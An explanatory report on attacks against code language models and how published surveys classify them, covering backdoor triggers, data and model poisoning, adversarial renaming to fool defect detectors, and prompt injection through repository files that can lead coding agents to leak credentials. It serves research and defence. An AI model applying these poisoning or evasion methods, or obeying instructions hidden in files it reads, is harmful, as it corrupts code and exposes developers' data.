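# Attacks on code language models and defences against them: how research classifies them and what gaps appear

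## What code language models are and where they can be attacked

A code language model is a language model that takes source code as input or produces it as output. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this wide sense. It covers both CodeBERT, a small research model from 2020 that people adapt to one task at a time, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model that handles code along with many other kinds of text.

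*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traces code language models to 2012, when Hindle and co-workers brought n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it, into software engineering. Modern models are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers use them daily through tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, and Claude Code, which works on whole tasks from a terminal. Success rates on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, have risen from single digits to over 95%, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

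Researchers have mostly tested attacks on the smaller models. Chen and colleagues reviewed 68 papers from 2018 to August 2024 and listed two dozen that experimented on CodeBERT and one that used GPT-4. Much of the evidence therefore concerns models trained for a single task, and it may not apply to the assistants that programmers use now.

### What the models do

Researchers divide these models' tasks into understanding and generation. In an understanding task, the model reads code and returns a label, a score or a ranking. Defect detection means deciding whether code contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Clone detection means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and code search means finding the function that matches a request in ordinary language. In a generation task, the model writes code or text. It may continue unfinished code (completion), describe in ordinary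 language what a function does (summarisation), or rewrite a program in another programming language (translation).

These definitions follow *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 14 datasets for ten tasks. Many attack experiments take their test data from it or from the older datasets it includes, such as Devign, which has 27,318 hand-labelled C functions for defect detection.

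The division between the two families is a convention. Lu and colleagues sort tasks by input and output, which puts defect detection and completion in one group. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on Software Engineering Tasks* (2023) labels clone and defect detection as understanding and translation as generation. Chen and colleagues count code search with the first family and summarisation with the second. The distinction is still useful because it changes what an attacker has to achieve. An attacker only has to flip one label to defeat a defect detector, but usually wants a completion model to produce a particular insecure line inside output that otherwise looks competent, and success is then harder to define.

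Both kinds of model come out of the same procedure. Chen and colleagues write a model as a function $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and training as a search for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The loss is large when a defect detector gives the right label a low probability, or when a completion model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. An attacker can change the training pairs $(x, y)$, interfere with the search for $\theta$ or with the finished weights, or change the $x$ that the model receives after training.

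### From raw data to a working agent

Who can do which of these things depends on the stage of the model's life cycle. According to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), different organisations often collect the data for a generative model, train it, deploy it and build applications on it. An attacker can exploit the trust each organisation places in the one before it.

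Developers of code models begin by collecting source code from public platforms such as GitHub, often mixed with ordinary web text. Anyone can publish on these platforms, so an attacker can plant material there and hope that a developer collects it. NIST describes a more reliable route, which exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Both are forms of data poisoning, which means placing malicious examples in data that someone else will train on. The attacker needs no access to the model and may not know which model will use the data.

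The next phase is pre-training, which is long and expensive. The model learns general patterns by predicting missing or following pieces of text. Outsiders can influence this phase only through examples they have already planted in the training data, but those may be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained general text models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave them a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In this study, the trigger made the models produce gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers chose gibberish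 because they could measure it during pre-training. An attacker might need a different number of documents to make a model write subtly flawed code.

In model poisoning, the attacker runs the training, which puts them in a much stronger position. They can choose all the data, alter the procedure and adjust the weights, and then release the corrupted model.

After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as labelled functions for defect detection or requests paired with good answers for an assistant. They often buy this data from contractors or use ratings from many human participants, so people who had no influence on pre-training can influence fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of altering the public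 web. Users may also influence fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues describe an attack by Sun and co-workers that inserts malicious code into a code generator through its feedback mechanism.

At release, the developer either publishes the weights or keeps them and sells access over the internet. Published weights let an attacker study the model's internals. They also make it normal to download models from strangers, who can offer poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a poisoned model that researchers at Mithril Security uploaded to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2023 to show that this was possible. A user's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, since NIST reports research in which backdoors survived it.

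Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed and the attacker works on the input. In the simplest case, the model receives one piece of code and returns one answer. The attacker may submit the code or may have written part of it earlier. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but the model processes them with the rest of the code, so misleading text in them can affect its answer. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tests ten open-weight code models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, against misleading context in comments. Attackers who can only send queries and read the replies may also try to recover training data or copy the model.

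The last step is to put the model inside a coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and uses tools to finish a programming task. An agent reads a great deal that its user never wrote, including project files, bug reports and web pages. In an attack called prompt injection, someone who can write to any of these sources hides instructions there, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports a case from July 2026 in which instructions hidden in Microsoft's service for managing software projects could lead an agent to fetch sensitive data with the developer's own permissions. *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (eWeek, 2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN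 security programme in which a code repository that looked clean put an agent's host computer and stored credentials at risk. A misled agent may act before anyone catches the mistake, whereas a misled defect detector only gives a wrong answer.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) divides this sequence more finely, into eight stages, with separate ones for packaging and for the documents that a model looks up while it works. It also does not treat the names of attacks as mutually exclusive, because many real attacks combine several. A backdoor attack spans two stages because the attacker plants the backdoor during training and triggers it during use.

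### Backdoors and adversarial examples

That two-part structure separates a backdoor from an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. A short function shows the difference:

```python
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

The function has a small flaw. It divides by zero when given an empty list, and the program stops. Suppose a company uses a code language model to detect defects, and the model correctly flags the function.

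An attacker who wants the detector to miss the flaw can start by renaming `total`. Renaming it consistently is a semantics-preserving transformation, a change to a program's text that leaves its behaviour the same. The attacker tries different names until the detector answers "no defect". The renamed function is then an adversarial example: $f(x) = y$ but $f(x') \neq y$, where $f$ is the detector, $x$ the original function, $x'$ the renamed one and $y$ the correct verdict. The attack exploits a weakness left by ordinary training and doesn't modify the detector. A name that changes the verdict for this function may not do so for another.

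To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to act before the detector is trained. The attacker chooses a variable name as the trigger, writes a number of flawed functions that contain it, labels them all as sound, and gets them into the training data. The trained detector then tends to classify flawed functions containing that name as sound, including `average` once someone renames its variable `total` to match, while it classifies all other code normally. The name would not have this effect on a detector trained on clean data.

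The two altered functions could look the same, but the adversarial example requires access only to the input, while the backdoor also requires access to the training data or the training process. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature on predictive models that require control of both training and test data. With completion models, however, the attacker may not need to alter the input. Yang and colleagues explain that the attacker can choose a trigger that already occurs in the victims' own files, such as a common file operation or text that identifies a certain company.

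Function and variable names are a natural target because models rely on them even when trained on clean data, and an attacker can change them without breaking the program. Lu and colleagues replaced these names in Python code with neutral placeholders and measured code search by mean reciprocal rank, a score that reaches 1 when the right function always comes first. CodeBERT's score fell from 0.869 to 0.507. The experiment involved no attacker, and a human searcher would also miss the information that good names carry, but the size of the drop shows that CodeBERT relies heavily on names.

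### The basic measures

Four measures come up in nearly every experiment. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untampered inputs that the model handles correctly. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues the trigger was meant to make a model switch from English to German: the attack success rate was the share of outputs with the trigger that switched, and clean accuracy the share without it that did not. The designer of a backdoor wants both to be high. If clean accuracy drops, the model's owner may notice during routine testing that something is wrong. (Papers differ on the exact formulas, above all on which attempts count.)

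The other two measures describe detectors, such as a filter that looks for poisoned examples before training. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector finds. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. For example, in a dataset of 10,000 functions of which 100 are poisoned, a filter might flag 280 functions, including 80 of the poisoned ones. Its recall is 80%, and its false positive rate is 200 out of 9,900, or about 2%. Even at this low rate, five out of every seven flagged functions are clean, because the dataset contains far more clean functions than poisoned ones.

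A filter's recall can also overstate how much protection it gives. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. If that holds for code, a filter with 90% recall still fails against an attacker who plants ten times as many examples as the backdoor needs.

### Three subjects that share a vocabulary

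Papers on "the security of code models" may cover attacks on the model, insecure code that a model writes without being attacked, or the use of models to find vulnerabilities in software. This report is about attacks on the model.

The second subject has its own large literature. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites the best-known result, from Pearce and co-workers, who gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks in which dangerous mistakes are common and found exploitable vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of the resulting programs. Copilot had learned these mistakes from public code, which is full of them, and not from a poisoning attack. Human review did not make up for this in a controlled study that the same paper cites, where participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure.

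In the third subject, defenders use the model as a tool. Chen and colleagues' review excludes papers that only build vulnerability detectors. A detector can also be attacked, as in the example of `average`, and research on how to fool it belongs to the first subject.

Insecure code from unattacked models matters here only where surveys or benchmarks mix it with attacks. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, for example, treats the two together in its safety chapter. Researchers also reuse datasets from one area in the other. Cotroneo and co-workers, whose study Chen and colleagues summarise, built a dataset for poisoning experiments from SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, two collections made for testing whether models write secure code. It contains 568 secure snippets and 255 vulnerable ones. After poisoning less than 3% of the training data, they found that up to 41% of the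 generated code was vulnerable. The figure for the unattacked Copilot is almost the same, though the models and tasks were different, so the match means nothing in itself. A rate of insecure output is evidence of an attack only when compared with the rate for the same model, on the same tasks, without the poison.

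## How published surveys divide the field

Surveys of attacks on code language models differ on what the main kinds of attack are. These differences affect conclusions as well as labels. For example, a claim that researchers have neglected some defence depends on which papers count as work on that defence, and readers can judge the count only if they know how the papers were sorted.

A good classification uses one principle of division at each level, such as what the attacker knows. Its categories do not overlap, and they cover every work in the field. Different people who sort the same works get much the same result. Suppose a survey used the categories "backdoors", "black-box attacks" (the attacker cannot see the model's internals) and "attacks on code search", which follow three different principles. A backdoor planted in a code search model by someone who cannot see its internals would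 belong in all three. A white-box attack (the attacker can see the internals) on a defect detector would belong in none, unless it planted a backdoor. These conditions are easier to meet when classifying single attacks than when classifying papers, because one paper often describes several attacks.

### Sorting by how the attacker reaches the model

Chen and colleagues first collected 10,267 papers by hand from twelve leading venues, half in software engineering and half in security, and found 14 relevant ones. They drew search terms from these 14 and then added more. They paired about forty terms for code models and their tasks with 11 terms for security, and searched six databases for the resulting 407 pairs, covering 2018 to August 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 12,142 papers.

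Chen and colleagues removed books, theses and papers in other languages, which left 8,851, and then reviews and technical reports, which left 7,218. The largest cut came from removing papers that didn't use a code language model, which left only 461. Of those, 60 contained an attack, a defence or other work on the security of the models. Chen and colleagues then followed citations in both directions from the 60, found 1,645 more candidates and kept eight. This low yield suggests that the keyword search had missed few relevant papers.

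They built the categories by open coding, which means giving each paper short descriptive phrases and then grouping similar phrases from the bottom up. Two authors did this from the abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions. A third person with five years' experience in the field settled disagreements. A paper that fitted several categories went into all of them. The result was this tree:

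| Branch | Categories | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks | Data poisoning; model poisoning | Whether the attacker controls only the training data or the training itself |
| Adversarial attacks | White-box; black-box | Whether the attacker knows the model's internals |
| Backdoor defences | Before, during or after training | When the defence acts |
| Adversarial defences | Input modification; model modification; additional models | What the defender changes or adds |

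Chen and colleagues use "pre-training" to describe backdoor defences that act before any training starts, such as filtering the data, although the term usually means the long first phase of training. Input modification, despite its name, includes adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.

Each row of the tree uses one principle of division, which is valid, but the principle changes from row to row. The tree divides backdoor defences by timing and adversarial defences by mechanism, so readers cannot use it to compare how well the two groups cover each stage of a model's life. Chen and colleagues also explain the division between data and model poisoning in two ways, first by the attacker's knowledge and then by the attacker's control. These do not always match, since an attacker may know everything about a model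 with published weights but control only a few files in the data for its next version.

The categories of adversarial defence also overlap. SPACE, a method from 2022, performs adversarial training on the model's internal numerical representations of code. This is input modification by Chen and colleagues' definitions, but they list SPACE under additional models. They also list RADAR-Defense there, although they describe it as improving the input and leaving the original model unchanged.

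### Sorting by the property harmed

Yang and colleagues begin from three properties that security engineers traditionally try to protect: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody can corrupt what a system does) and availability (the system stays usable). They collected 79 papers by searching eight databases, following citations, and adding papers by hand from leading venues and recent preprints. They do not list their search terms or say how many papers they rejected, so nobody could repeat the search.

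Their survey has three branches, each with its own list of defences:

- Poisoning attacks harm integrity or availability. The subdivisions follow what the attacker can tamper with: the data, the instruction prompts that third parties supply to large models, fine-tuning, or pre-training.
- Evasion attacks, their name for attacks with adversarial examples, harm integrity. They may be white-box or black-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker either queries the target or prepares the examples on a substitute model and carries them over.
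- Privacy attacks harm confidentiality. They reveal whether a given example was in the training data, extract that data, or copy the model's abilities.

Splitting black-box attacks in this way solves a problem in Chen and colleagues' classification. They define a black-box attacker as someone who can only send queries and watch the outputs, yet they classify CodeTAE as a black-box attack, even though its attacker needs only a publicly released model on which the victim's model may be based.

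The branches are divided by technique and labelled with the three properties, and integrity appears in two of them. Within poisoning, Yang and colleagues first define availability attacks as those that degrade a model's usefulness and integrity attacks as those that control its output. They then distinguish the two by trigger. An attack counts against availability if its trigger is a pattern that already occurs in ordinary code, and against integrity if the pattern is artificial. Two attacks that make a completion model suggest the same insecure line can therefore be classified under different properties.

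Yang and colleagues include a category, "poisoning for good", that has no counterpart in Chen and colleagues' tree. It covers data poisoning used as a defence, in which code owners plant triggers in their own code so that they can later show that someone trained on it without permission. Yang and colleagues list one such method, CoProtector, both in this category and among the defences against privacy attacks. It would appear only once if they classified methods by technique alone or by purpose alone.

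### Sorting triggers and tasks

Two narrower reviews, mostly by the same people, deal only with trojans, another word for backdoors. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) covers 21 papers, eleven on explaining how neural models work and ten on trojans. A few papers in each group concern images or ordinary language. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same scheme to ten papers on poisoning code models, chosen for their date, venue and the originality of the attack.

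They built no tree. Instead they describe each trigger under six headings:

- the stage of training at which it enters the model;
- whether it lies in one part of the input or several, such as the code and a comment;
- whether the attacker adds it to random examples or only to those with some property, such as a company's name;
- whether it stays the same or varies from example to example;
- whether it changes what the code does;
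- whether it consists of one token (a word or symbol as the model reads it) or several.

Librarians call this a faceted classification. It suits attacks well because nobody has to decide whether the stage or the form of a trigger matters more. If two reviewers disagree, a reader can see which heading they disagree on.

The details are less convincing. The 2023 survey calls the headings orthogonal, meaning that the answer to one should not determine the answer to another. But Hussain and colleagues note that a trigger tied to a company's name automatically spans several parts of the input. They also define a "structural" trigger as one that changes the meaning of the code, yet their examples include statements behind a condition that can never be true. Such statements never run, so they don't change what the program does, and by the definition these triggers belong in the opposite category.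 Two people could easily sort them differently, depending on whether they followed the definition or the examples.

A much larger review from December 2025 divides the field by task. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose letters stand for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security, sorts 149 technical papers published since 2019 into code generation, the detection of bugs and vulnerabilities, and translation between programming languages. Wu, Li and colleagues chose these tasks because together they follow code from creation through analysis to migration.

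This arrangement suits someone about to deploy a particular tool. It is less useful for comparing attacks, because poisoning appears under both generation and detection. Wu and colleagues also cover insecure code produced by models that haven't been attacked, so their count of 149 papers isn't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 68. The three tasks leave out code search and authorship attribution (working out who wrote a program), which are both frequent targets in the attack literature.

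### The same work in different places

Three papers that appear in both of the main surveys show how far the sorting depends on the scheme.

| Work | Chen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and co-workers, 2021: code completion | Backdoor attack, by data and by model poisoning | Availability attack, by data and by model poisoning |
| Wan and co-workers, 2022: code search | Data poisoning | Model poisoning during fine-tuning |
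| RoPGen, 2022: authorship attribution | Input modification | Model ensembling |

The surveys' disagreement about the paper by Schuster and co-workers is mostly about terminology. Both record that the paper tests two methods, and both describe an attacker who makes a completion model suggest insecure code. Yang and colleagues classify it as an attack on availability only because the triggers occur naturally in the victims' files. They classify TrojanPuzzle, a later attack on code completion, under integrity, although they say it also produces unsafe code. Under an ordinary reading of the three properties, both attacks would fall under integrity, since the model stays usable but its suggestions are corrupted.

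The surveys disagree about the attacker's position in the attack by Wan and co-workers. Data poisoning requires someone who can publish code and wait, whereas model poisoning requires someone who runs the victim's training. A company that trains its own models would worry about these to very different degrees. Neither survey describes anything in the attack that requires control of the training. The experiments can't show which classification is right, because researchers who study data poisoning also have to train the poisoned model themselves to see whether the attack works. The classification depends on the position they assume for the attacker, which a reader can easily confuse with their own role in the experiment.

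The 2024 trojan review defines data poisoning differently from the larger surveys. Hussain and colleagues use the term whenever a model learns its backdoor from altered examples, and keep a separate term for direct changes to weights or architecture. They say they cover only data poisoning. Their ten papers include Wan and co-workers, but also a 2023 attack by Li and co-workers in which the attacker controls pre-training, which both larger surveys call model poisoning. "Data poisoning" therefore refers to what the attacker alters in this review and to the attacker's position in the larger surveys, so adding up figures across them would mix two different categories.

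RoPGen adds altered programs to the training data (data augmentation) and also trains sections of the network separately. Each survey classified it by a different one of these parts, though Yang and colleagues cite it under data augmentation as well. Sorting components instead of whole papers would avoid this disagreement.

Three cases can't show how often two careful people would differ, especially when each group was using its own categories. The usual way to find out is for two coders to sort the same papers separately and then to report their agreement, corrected for luck. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

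$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when one category is much larger than the other. Chen and colleagues call 33 of their 40 adversarial attack papers black-box. Two coders who applied that label at random, each at the same rate, would still agree on 71% of the papers. If two coders agreed on 90%, kappa would be only about 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

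Chen and colleagues report no such figure. They say that the coders reached consensus on every paper, but not how often the coders had disagreed before discussion. Yang and colleagues report neither a coding procedure nor a measure of agreement.

Some of Chen and colleagues' entries suggest that the sorting was not easy. They discuss CARROTA, an attack from 2022, in their section on black-box attacks and include it in the table of those attacks, but label it "white-box" there. They describe it as using gradients, which show how each change to the input would affect the model's error and which an attacker can normally get only from inside the model. They also list a 2020 paper by Bielik and co-workers as a white-box attack, although they describe its purpose as making models more robust. The paper's method does generate adversarial examples, but it uses them to train a model that can decline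 to answer when unsure, which makes it a defence by purpose.

### Works that fit the tree badly

Other works don't fit their category because they lack the feature that defines it. PELICAN, from 2023, searches normally trained models for short sequences of instructions that already cause mistakes, and adds these sequences to compiled programs. Chen and colleagues say that no attacker implanted these weaknesses, but they still classify PELICAN as model poisoning, which they define by the attacker's control over training.

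This is presumably because PELICAN's instruction sequences work like triggers, since the same short sequence can mislead a model on many programs. That resemblance matters to someone scanning a finished model for backdoors. But a tree that divides attacks by when the attacker acts should put PELICAN with the adversarial attacks, because the attacker changes only the input. A reader of the current tree might wrongly conclude that developers can prevent the attack by guarding their training process.

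SVEN, also from 2023, is harder to classify. It steers a code generator towards a chosen property, such as secure code, and Chen and colleagues class it as a defence against adversarial attacks. They mention tests with crafted adversarial examples, but the result they report is that one model wrote secure code 92.3% of the time. This figure measures models' ordinary tendency to write insecure code rather than their resistance to an attacker.

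SVEN also fits poorly in its subcategory, model modification, because Chen and colleagues say it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is the only entry there, so moving it would leave the subcategory empty. Someone who read only the tree would conclude from this one misplaced method that researchers had tried changing the model to defend against adversarial examples.

The last group of misfits may not meet the survey's own criteria, which admit only papers that claim to use a code language model. The survey includes a 2021 paper in which Severi and co-workers poisoned systems that classify Windows programs, Android apps and PDF files as harmless or malicious. The systems were decision-tree ensembles, a linear classifier and a neural network that work from measured features of a file. None of them is a language model, and a PDF file is not source code. The survey also includes MalwareTotal,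 from 2024, which evades malware detectors including ClamAV, an antivirus program that looks for known signatures.

Chen and colleagues chose 2018 as the start of their survey period because they regard a paper by Meng and co-workers from that year as the first on the security of code language models. But Chen and colleagues' own table shows that the paper attacked random forests and support vector machines, two older kinds of classifier, rather than language models. The classifiers were used to identify who wrote compiled programs.

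Including such work can be justified, because the attackers must make sure the altered program still runs, as anyone attacking a code model must, and methods can carry over. By that reasoning, though, the survey should also have covered the large separate literature on evading malware detectors, from which it includes only a couple of examples. Its scope therefore fits neither a narrow definition of the field nor a wide one, and probably results from the search terms, which included "malware classification" and "authorship attribution".

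### What the search could find

The security terms shaped the tree even more directly. Two of the 11 are general, "model security" and "model robustness". The other nine cover backdoor attacks and defences, data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, adversarial attacks and defences, and white-box and black-box attacks. Every attack category in the finished tree is on this list. Open coding is supposed to derive categories from the papers, but the researchers had already used the category names to select the papers.

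None of the terms refers to privacy, membership inference (finding out whether an example was in the training data), data extraction or model copying. The survey's background section does cite a division of threats to neural networks into four types: copying a model, recovering information about its training data, poisoning it and attacking it with adversarial examples. Only poisoning and adversarial examples became branches of the tree. At the end, the survey lists privacy leaks and membership inference as subjects for future work, but not model copying.

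The tree omits privacy attacks on code models, though Yang and colleagues' survey cites a dozen papers on them. That survey dates from September 2024, a month after Chen and colleagues' search ended. Following citations might have brought some of these papers into Chen and colleagues' collection, but they kept only papers about security, and in practice they seem to have taken that to mean backdoors and adversarial examples.

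Neither survey has a category for prompt injection. Chen and colleagues did not search for it, but they mention it in their background section and in their summary of the 2024 attack by Sun and co-workers, which works through a code generator's feedback mechanism. They say the attack can lead to prompt injection as well as backdoors, but classify it only as data poisoning. Yang and colleagues name prompt injection among the new risks of large models that researchers should study next. By the end of 2025, Wu and colleagues had listed it among the threats to code generation while a model is in use.

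## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

Surveys can put the same paper in two categories because they make different assumptions about its attacker. A threat model makes these assumptions explicit: the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and constraints, and the stage at which the attacker acts.

For an attack on a finished model, much of this fits into one line:

$$\text{find } x' \in T(x)\ \text{ such that } f(x') \neq y,\ \text{ using at most } q \text{ queries}$$

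As before, $f$ is the model, $x$ the original code and $y$ the correct answer. $T(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use, and $q$ is the number of times the attacker can query the model.

Someone who attacks the training data instead chooses a set of examples $P$ to add to the clean data $D$, hoping that a model trained on both will give the output they want. There is usually a limit $\varepsilon$ on the share of the combined data that $P$ can make up, so that $|P| \leq \varepsilon\,|D \cup P|$. The attacker's knowledge determines how well they can search for $x'$ or $P$, although it appears in neither formula.

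### The parts of a threat model

Chen and colleagues call an attack untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong output, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular output $t$, so that $f(x') = t$. The distinction matters for completion models but disappears for a defect detector with two labels, because there is only one wrong answer.

The word "targeted" may describe the output, the input or the victim of an attack. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change the model's output on a few chosen inputs. Schuster and colleagues' attack on code completion could aim at all users or only at those of one company.

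Attackers' goals also differ in whether they harm integrity, availability or confidentiality. Availability attacks on code models need not make the model useless. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes an attack that raises a code generator's energy consumption by poisoning the material it retrieves. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that make a vulnerability detector produce more false alarms than analysts can check. Each false alarm is an integrity error, but the attacker aims to stop people from using the detector.

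For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's output. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) studies a related case, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who tries to make a security-trained model write insecure code. The code may not harm the attacker, but it damages the provider's reputation and harms people who later use it.

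An attacker may know about the model's task, architecture, weights, training data or defences. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) separates this knowledge from capability, which is what the attacker can alter. For example, an attacker who downloads an open-weight model can inspect every weight but can't change the copy that a company runs, while planting files in a training set can change a model without any knowledge of its weights.

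Access may extend to the training data, the training process, the finished model through queries, or the surrounding context, such as project files that a coding agent reads. Constraints limit how the attacker may use that access. Yang and colleagues list these:

- Poisoned examples should make up no more than 5% of the training data.
- A trigger or an altered input should leave the code's behaviour unchanged and look natural to people and to automatic checks.
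- A poisoned model should work normally on other inputs.
- An attacker who sends queries should send few, because commercial services charge for them and may ban suspicious accounts.

The 5% limit applies only to data poisoning, since an attacker who runs the training can poison as much data as they like. The limit is a convention, and some data poisoning attacks in the same survey exceed it, with rates of up to 12% in one paper and 20% in another.

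The last part, stage, needs two entries for many attacks: when the attacker acts and when the effect appears. These may be months apart.

### Grades of black-box access

The term "black-box" covers attackers in very different positions, which Yang and colleagues divide into five grades. In the first three, the attacker sends no queries to the victim's model while preparing the attack. Instead, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, builds adversarial examples with full knowledge of it, and relies on the victim's model making the same mistakes.

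| Grade | What the attacker has | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, same dataset | A substitute trained on the victim's own training data | 1 |
| Transfer, same domain | A substitute trained on similar data | 1 |
| Transfer, other domain | A substitute trained on different data | 4 |
| Queries with scores | The victim's answer and its confidence | 13 |
| Queries with labels only | The victim's answer alone | 1 |

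The same-dataset paper, by Quiring and co-workers, attacks authorship attribution models and also appears in the row for queries with scores. For the transfer attack, the researchers collected several examples that fooled the substitute model and submitted the one that fooled it most strongly to the target. Liu and co-workers attacked the same task with similar data and varied how much of it the substitute and target shared. Their attack was most successful at 90% overlap, though its success did not rise steadily as overlap increased.

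In the other-domain setting, an attacker can use an openly published model as a substitute for the victim model without knowing the victim model's exact task. Zhang and co-workers found that even small substitute models could produce examples that misled large language models.

An attacker learns more from scores than from labels. Suppose the defect detector from earlier is 95% confident that the function `average` is flawed, and its confidence falls to 80% when the attacker renames a variable. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the new name helped and can build on it, while one who sees only labels learns almost nothing, because the detector still outputs "defect".

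An attacker targeting a commercial service will rarely have the exact training set, because companies that sell access to models seldom publish it. Similar data is easier to find, since much of it comes from GitHub.

Whether an attacker can get a model's scores depends on the product. For a general language model, the score would be the probability it gives to each token of its answer. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that since o1-preview the company had not supplied these probabilities for any of its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In January 2026, a user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them with reasoning switched off, but not when requesting answers in a fixed format. This user wanted to measure the model's confidence in classification labels, which an attacker would also want to do. That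 spring, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get the probabilities from GPT-5.4 but had trouble with its smaller version. These are users' reports about one company, but they suggest that an attack which needs scores could stop working after a product update.

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can sometimes estimate its probability scores. If the service picks its words with some randomness, the attacker can ask the same question $n$ times and count how often each answer appears. The standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the answer's true probability. For a probability near one half, a hundred queries give a standard error of about five percentage points, whereas an attacker who could see the score would need only one query.

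Yang and colleagues consider other-domain transfer the most practical setting for adversarial examples, because real systems commonly restrict access to training data, scores and queries. This is convincing for a detector that a company runs internally, but less so for a public coding assistant, where anyone with an account can send code and read the reply. A limited number of label-only queries is realistic there too. Yet the survey lists only one label-only attack, which also used a substitute model to decide where to insert code.

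### The NIST scheme and what code adds

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on all kinds of AI by the type of system, the stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They distinguish predictive systems from generative ones, much as researchers on code divide understanding tasks from generation tasks. They list six capabilities for attackers of predictive systems and four for attackers of generative ones. Three appear in both lists, so there are seven in all:

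| Capability | Type of system | Example with code models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Publishing files that a developer will collect |
| Model control | Both | Releasing a corrupted model |
| Query access | Both | Sending code to a service and reading the reply |
| Testing data control | Predictive | Renaming variables in a function that a detector will check |
| Label limit | Predictive | Planting functions that someone else will label |
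| Source code control | Predictive | Altering a library used in training |
| Resource control | Generative | Editing a document that a coding agent will read |

"Source code control" refers to the software that trains the model, not the code that the model reads. "Label limit" is a constraint, but the scheme has no separate dimension for constraints. Resource control is the most useful addition for code models, because the threat-model tables in Yang and colleagues' survey have no equivalent.

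"Black-box" also means different things in the two schemes. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for attackers with minimal knowledge and call attackers grey-box if they hold data distributed like the training data, which makes the same-dataset and same-domain attacks grey-box. Yang and colleagues use the terms inconsistently. In their chapter on privacy attacks, they call an attacker's knowledge of the data white-box if the attacker knows the whole training distribution and grey-box if the attacker has only part of the data. The same attacker could therefore be black-box in one chapter and, as far as data is concerned, white-box in another.

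Neither scheme treats source code as a type of data with its own rules. The NIST list of data types has images, text, audio, video, tables and cybersecurity data, which includes compiled programs. Vassilev and colleagues do explain the central difficulty in their discussion of cybersecurity data. A model works on numbers, and an attacker can easily calculate a change to them that would mislead it, but the changed numbers may not correspond to any working program.

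One wrong character can stop a program from compiling, whereas an image still displays if an attacker alters every pixel slightly. The altered program must also do the same thing as the original, and no general method can decide whether two programs behave the same. Researchers therefore restrict the set of allowed changes, $T(x)$, to those they know preserve behaviour, such as consistent renaming or adding code that never runs. A new variable name is also visible to anyone reading the code, unlike a pixel change too small to see, so it has to look like something a programmer would write.

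Not every attacker has to preserve a program's behaviour. An attacker who wants to get a malicious program past a detector must keep it working, but one who writes new files for a training set has no original program to preserve. Those files only have to look good enough to pass filtering.

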